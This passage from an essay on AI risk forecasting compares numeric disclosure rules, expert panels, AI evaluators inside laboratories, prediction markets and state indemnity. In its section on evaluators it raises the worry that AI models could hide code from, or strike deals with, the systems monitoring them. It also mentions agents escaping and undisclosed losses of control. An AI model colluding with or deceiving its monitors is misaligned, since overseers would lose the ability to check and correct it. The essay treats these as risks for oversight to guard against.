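Anyone could have scored the commercial forecasters, but their viewers didn't choose a channel by its calibration, so *s* was close to zero. A registry of AI developers' forecasts would have as little effect if customers, regulators and courts ignored the scores it published. Once somebody had measured the commercial forecasters' bias, viewers could easily correct for it by treating 20% as 5%. People could correct an AI developer's figures for common failures in the same way, but they would never have enough outcomes to work out the correction for catastrophes.

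A television station loses little by forecasting rain, but an AI developer that forecasts failures could lose customers. For rare failures, understating the risk is therefore probably a greater danger than overstating it.

### Remedies against each distortion

All five remedies below keep the developer as the forecaster but change what it must file or how others grade it. The ratings are judgements. Only the remedy of requiring numbers has direct experimental support, and those experiments tested whether readers understood a forecast, not whether the forecaster was honest.

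| Remedy | Vague wording | Warning of everything | Understating | Overstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required numbers | Strong | Weak alone | None alone | None alone |
| Forced ranking of failures | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Cap on total forecast incidents | None | Strong | Makes it worse | Some |
| Scored precursors | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Comparison between developers | None | Some | Fails if all understate | Fails if all overstate |

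**Required numbers** come first because most of the other remedies depend on them. The rule must require a single probability, since a developer could otherwise file a range as wide as Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons. A developer could still file a dishonest number, but it couldn't claim afterwards that readers had misunderstood the word "low".

A forced ranking makes the developer list its failures from most to least likely, without ties. It can't put everything at the top, so after an accident investigators could see whether the failure had been ranked third or fortieth. Publishing an order is also less alarming than publishing probabilities, which makes it easier to be honest. The order can still be tested against later incidents. If a developer ranked 20 failures and the next five incidents all came from the bottom half, a random ranking would do that badly only about 3% of the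 time. But a ranking can't reveal that a developer has divided all its probabilities by ten, because the order stays the same.

A cap limits the total number of incidents a developer may forecast, calculated by adding up its probabilities. If it gives 40 failures a 10% chance each, it is forecasting four incidents. Under a cap of two, it would have to choose which warnings it took seriously and lower or drop the rest. But the true number might be four, perhaps because a new model is much more dangerous than the last, and the cap would then force the developer to understate the risk when its warning mattered most.

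It would be better to publish the sum of the forecast probabilities and compare it with the number of incidents that occur. If the 40 failures are independent and none occurs, the developer probably overstated the risk, because the chance of that is only about 1.5% if its figures were right. If its forecasts had added up to half an incident and four happened, it had almost certainly understated the risk, since the chance of that would be about 0.2%. This check detects both overstatement and understatement, and it never requires anyone to file a false number.

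Scoring forecasts of precursors helps because precursors are more common than catastrophes, so shading is penalised more heavily and is easier to see. Suppose a precursor is too minor for anyone to blame the developer for failing to foresee it, so that *K* = 0. With *c* = 1 and *s* = 50, the developer shades its report down by one percentage point whatever the risk. A belief of 20% becomes a report of 19%, which hardly matters, whereas a belief of 1% would become a report of 0%. A developer with a good record on precursors could still shade its forecast of the catastrophe, but only by claiming that precursors rarely lead to catastrophe, which outsiders could at least dispute.

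Comparing developers works best when they all forecast the same list of failures and every forecast stays sealed until all have filed. If four companies put the chance of a break-in at about 5% and a fifth puts it at 0.1%, the fifth should explain the difference. It may have better safeguards, so it is fairer to compare each company's forecasts with its own incidents. The registry should publish those records without naming a winner, because a contest would reward exaggeration. Even then, if all five companies fear losing customers, they may all file figures that are too low, and the agreement between them will make those figures look accurate. Only a forecast from someone who doesn't sell AI models could expose that.

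## Forecasts made by outsiders, AI systems, markets and insurers

If all developers skew their forecasts in the same direction, an investigator needs an estimate from a source with different incentives. Forecasting panels, AI systems, betting markets and insurers could each provide one. They differ mainly in how much they know about a developer's models and in what they lose by being wrong.

### Panels of forecasters and experts

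The Forecasting Research Institute has run several panels on AI risk, one of which forecast the results of an experiment that has since finished. In 2025 a non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

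| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. If the two groups were about the same size, the 5.2% success rate represents only four people, so luck could have moved the result a little, but it can't explain the whole error. With a true success rate of 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been under 1%, so even the superforecasters' estimate was probably too high. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts despite knowing the work best. However, the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain because the groups were small.

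The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After they learned the results of the trial, the median fell to 0.2%. By their own estimates, it would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a similar exercise with 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of such an outbreak at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

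Panels have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The panel's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, which is a good reason to use a panel instead of a single expert. But members who did well on the short-term questions held no consistent view about long-term risks, so a registry could not use their scores to decide whose forecast of a catastrophe to trust.

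A panel's forecast can depend more on who its members are than on what they discuss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A developer that chose its own panel could get nearly any figure between the two.

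A forecasting panel also has only the information that others disclose. For example, no outside forecaster could have known in February 2026 that Anthropic's classifiers were not running for its contractors.

### AI evaluators inside the laboratory

Abaluck wants to solve this problem by having AI models read the developers' files. His proposal works as follows.

1. A government agency, or an organisation it hires, builds several forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, on top of different frontier models. The laboratories don't know which models it uses.
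2. The evaluators can read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes at every frontier laboratory.
3. Each evaluator separately forecasts the chance of specific disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the laboratory's plans go ahead. It also forecasts more frequent events, so that people can check its accuracy.
4. Regulators see the probabilities on a dashboard, and a rule fixed in advance combines them into one headline figure.
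5. If that figure passes a threshold, the regulator pauses development and people audit the laboratory. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Abaluck leaves the threshold open, though he thinks a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action. He suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the individual risks, but this could hide a much higher combined risk. With a 10% threshold, ten independent risks of 9% each would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 61%. A pause would also void the forecast that triggered it, so the evaluators' reputation would depend on their forecasts of smaller events.

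Laboratories would worry about leaking secrets to competitors. If a Claude model read all of OpenAI's code, for example, Anthropic might be able to reconstruct it. Abaluck would run the evaluators on secure computers with no outgoing connection, and release only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. After an accident, the explanation could be more useful than the probabilities, because it would record which files had raised them.

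Because a laboratory might also withhold information, Abaluck proposes regular audits of what it hands over, with large fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. These penalties would work poorly against staff who discuss a danger aloud and write nothing down. He is more worried that AI models will hide code from the evaluators or strike deals with them, and he doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. Using evaluators from several companies helps, but they would all still be frontier models, the same kind of system whose risks they are estimating.

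### How well AI systems forecast

When Abaluck wrote in June 2026, the best evidence came from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of how well AI systems forecast future events. He compared the best models of 2025 and 2026 with those of 2024, using overlapping models to put both periods on the same scale, and found that accuracy had improved (p = 0.013). He judged the best models to be about as good as the median member of the public who took the test, but still worse than superforecasters.

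In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems had likely closed that gap, with systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on their scores from that year. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

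In contests on the forecasting website Metaculus, people and bots answer the same new questions. In mid-2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. Metaculus reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026, over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a regulator would do better with a few strong evaluators than with a crowd of weak ones.

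AI systems can therefore forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best people. On ForecastBench's questions about prediction markets, however, forecasters see the market's current price, and Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten it. Some of their apparent skill may come from staying close to a good price. An evaluator inside a laboratory would have no such price when estimating the chance that the laboratory's agents will escape in March.

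Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, identifies two more weaknesses that affect Abaluck's plan. Every forecast in the plan is conditional, and about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. The second weakness is that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, and an evaluator with the same bias would tend to warn regulators too late. In summer 2026, forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

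Alexander also describes an attempt to measure whether AI can predict the effect of an action, which conditional forecasts don't reveal. Researchers at the institute use the strategy game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. If this works, evaluators might eventually estimate how much a safeguard reduces a risk.

Abaluck accepts that his evaluators need testing first. He would check whether inside information lets them beat public forecasts on questions such as release dates and the test scores of unreleased models. They would also have to predict events more closely related to the danger. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network by a factor of 52, compared with four for a skilled human. An evaluator could forecast the speed-up the next model will achieve on a harder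 version of the task. Finally, the evaluators would have to beat superforecasters and market prices on the same questions. Until they pass these tests, he would supplement them with less frequent forecasts by people.

### Prediction markets

A contract on a prediction market might pay $1 if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems by August, and nothing otherwise. If it costs 6 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 6%. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% expects to gain 4 cents by buying, and their purchases push the price up.

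This works only if the market is large enough to reward research. A trader who can buy only 500 contracts at that price expects to make $20, which is too little to pay for an afternoon of research. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) found that Kalshi and Polymarket markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those lasting at least 90 days. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 attracted about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant pushed them over it. Markets on AI had attracted about $25 million in total, mostly on questions such as which company would have the top model on a given date.

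Sponsors could pay for better markets. Sempere (2026), in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, imagines 100 questions about AI, each backed by $1 million, though he thinks there are more efficient ways to spend the $100 million. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, suggest that AI companies and donors pay traders to keep such markets active. They also say that a workable contract needs an outcome that is easy to verify and a source that doesn't depend on one company's voluntary disclosures. Many AI failures don't meet these conditions. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed only some of its losses of control, a market that relied on the company's announcements would have paid out on the wrong total.

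Low prices are also unreliable. Suppose everyone knows that an event won't happen this year, but the contract costs 3 cents. A trader can bet against it by paying 97 cents now to receive $1 in a year, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody has a reason to correct the price. Unless the platform pays interest on stakes, a one-year market can't reliably distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.02% risk.

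A developer's staff usually know the most about its risks, and they are increasingly betting on prediction markets. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, describes the practice as unprecedented in scale. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that bets on a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with such markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate. That is partly right, but traders who expect to lose to insiders may leave, which shrinks the market. A bet on an accident also gives an engineer a reason to let one happen. If companies ban their staff from betting, as they have good reason to,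 the price will lack the information that would make it a useful check on the developer.

A developer could instead run a market for its own staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the main results. Ford's market predicted weekly car sales with 25% less squared error than the company's experts, though a gap that large could arise by luck about one time in ten. Google's markets were too optimistic, which would be a worrying bias in forecasts of accidents. Participation need not be a problem, since about 20% of Google's employees placed bets over three years, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, and Abaluck would give laboratory staff money that they have to trade with. The harder problem is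 that managers control the market, and lawyers who advise against written forecasts would object just as strongly to market prices.

Prediction markets cannot measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $1 if it happens. The contract's price should be near zero whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%. Prices for disasters with survivors are distorted too, since the platform may not survive to pay, or the money may buy very little. Metaculus avoids the payment problem by awarding points instead of money, and it asks people to give their true beliefs on extinction questions, according to a comment on Astral Codex Ten. But points would also be worthless after extinction, so they give forecasters no reason to comply.

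### Insurance and state indemnity

Insurers have a stronger reason than most forecasters to be accurate, because they lose money on claims if they underestimate a risk and lose customers to cheaper competitors if they overestimate it. They can also demand information from a developer before agreeing to cover it.

Outsiders can infer part of an insurer's risk estimate from its premium. Suppose an insurer charges $1.5 million a year for $100 million of cover and keeps a third for costs and profit. It expects to pay out $1 million a year. That would imply a 1% chance of a claim each year if every claim were for the full $100 million, but about 10% if a typical claim were for $10 million. Outsiders can't work out the probability unless the insurer also files the size of claim it expects. An insurer also has no reason to study losses above its limit, because it pays the same $100 million whether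 the accident costs $200 million or $2 trillion.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state cover the risks that insurers can't. Developers above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. The US government set indemnity fees for nuclear plants without such estimates. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

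The government would estimate the risk by surveying independent experts and the developers every year, and would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster exceeds 1%. Respondents predict that 30% will say yes, and 45% do. In a simple version, "yes" scores ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41 and "no" scores ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.24. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who believe the answer is yes expect more people to agree with them than the average respondent does. They therefore expect to score highest by saying what they believe.

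This has a great advantage over a market, because respondents don't have to wait for a disaster to be paid. But developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. To counter this, Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Under the second rule, a developer could lower only its competitors' fees by lying, so it would gain nothing unless they lied in return. Trout would fine developers for colluding, reward whistleblowers, and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

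The method can't correct a mistake that most experts share. If the government had asked the wet-lab panel how much AI would help novices, it would have rewarded honest answers that were too high. Trout's sample question is about "an AI trained on compute x" and doesn't name a developer. Much like the nuclear fees, a price based on the answers would depend on size but not on safeguards. To reward careful developers, the survey would need separate questions about each company, and most outside experts would know too little to answer them. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

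### A second number for a dispute

| Source | What it knows | What it gains from accuracy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Public information, plus anything it is shown | Reputation, fees or prizes | Depends on who sits on it; misses inside facts |
| AI evaluators | The developer's code and notes | Nothing itself; its operator keeps its contract | Weak on conditional questions and AI progress; may miss hidden material |
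| Public market | Whatever traders know, sometimes illegally | Trading profits | Too little trading; useless for extinction |
| Internal market | What staff know | Small prizes | Optimism; managers can close it |
| Insurer | What the developer must disclose | Profit | Mixes probability with cost; ignores losses above its limit |
| Indemnity survey | What experts and developers report | Survey rewards | Shared mistakes; collusion |

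A second forecast helps in a dispute only if it covers the same event, period and conditions as the developer's forecast. Most public markets and insurance premiums do not, although an insurer could file the probability behind its premium. The best candidates are therefore panels and evaluators. A panel using public information would show what a well-informed outsider could have anticipated. An evaluator with access to the developer's files would show what someone could have worked out from them, which is closer to what a court asks about reasonable care.

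Suppose a developer files a 0.5% chance of a break-in, a panel files 1% and an evaluator files 8%, and then a break-in happens. The panel's figure supports the developer's claim that the danger was not generally obvious. The evaluator's figure suggests that the company's files contained a warning, and investigators could use the evaluator's sealed explanation to decide where to look. If the panel had also filed 8%, the developer could hardly call the break-in unforeseeable. If all three had filed 0.5%, the developer would have a much better defence than its own figure alone, unless all three had made the same mistake about how fast AI was improving.

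Evaluators have not yet passed the tests Abaluck sets for them, so for now the most practical second forecast, to set beside the developer's own, would come from people with inside access. METR's reviewers have already read withheld parts of Anthropic's reports, but they gave their verdicts in words rather than numbers. A registry could give a small panel the same access, pay it from a levy on all developers, and keep its forecasts sealed until the developer had filed its own. AI forecasters could answer the same questions at little extra cost, which would also build the track record needed to judge them.

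The indemnity survey may be the best available source of forecasts for the worst catastrophes because it does not rely on observing outcomes. If independent experts put the risk of such a catastrophe at 0.2% and the developer put it at 0.001%, neither figure could be shown to be right, but the developer would at least have to explain the 200-fold difference before releasing the model.
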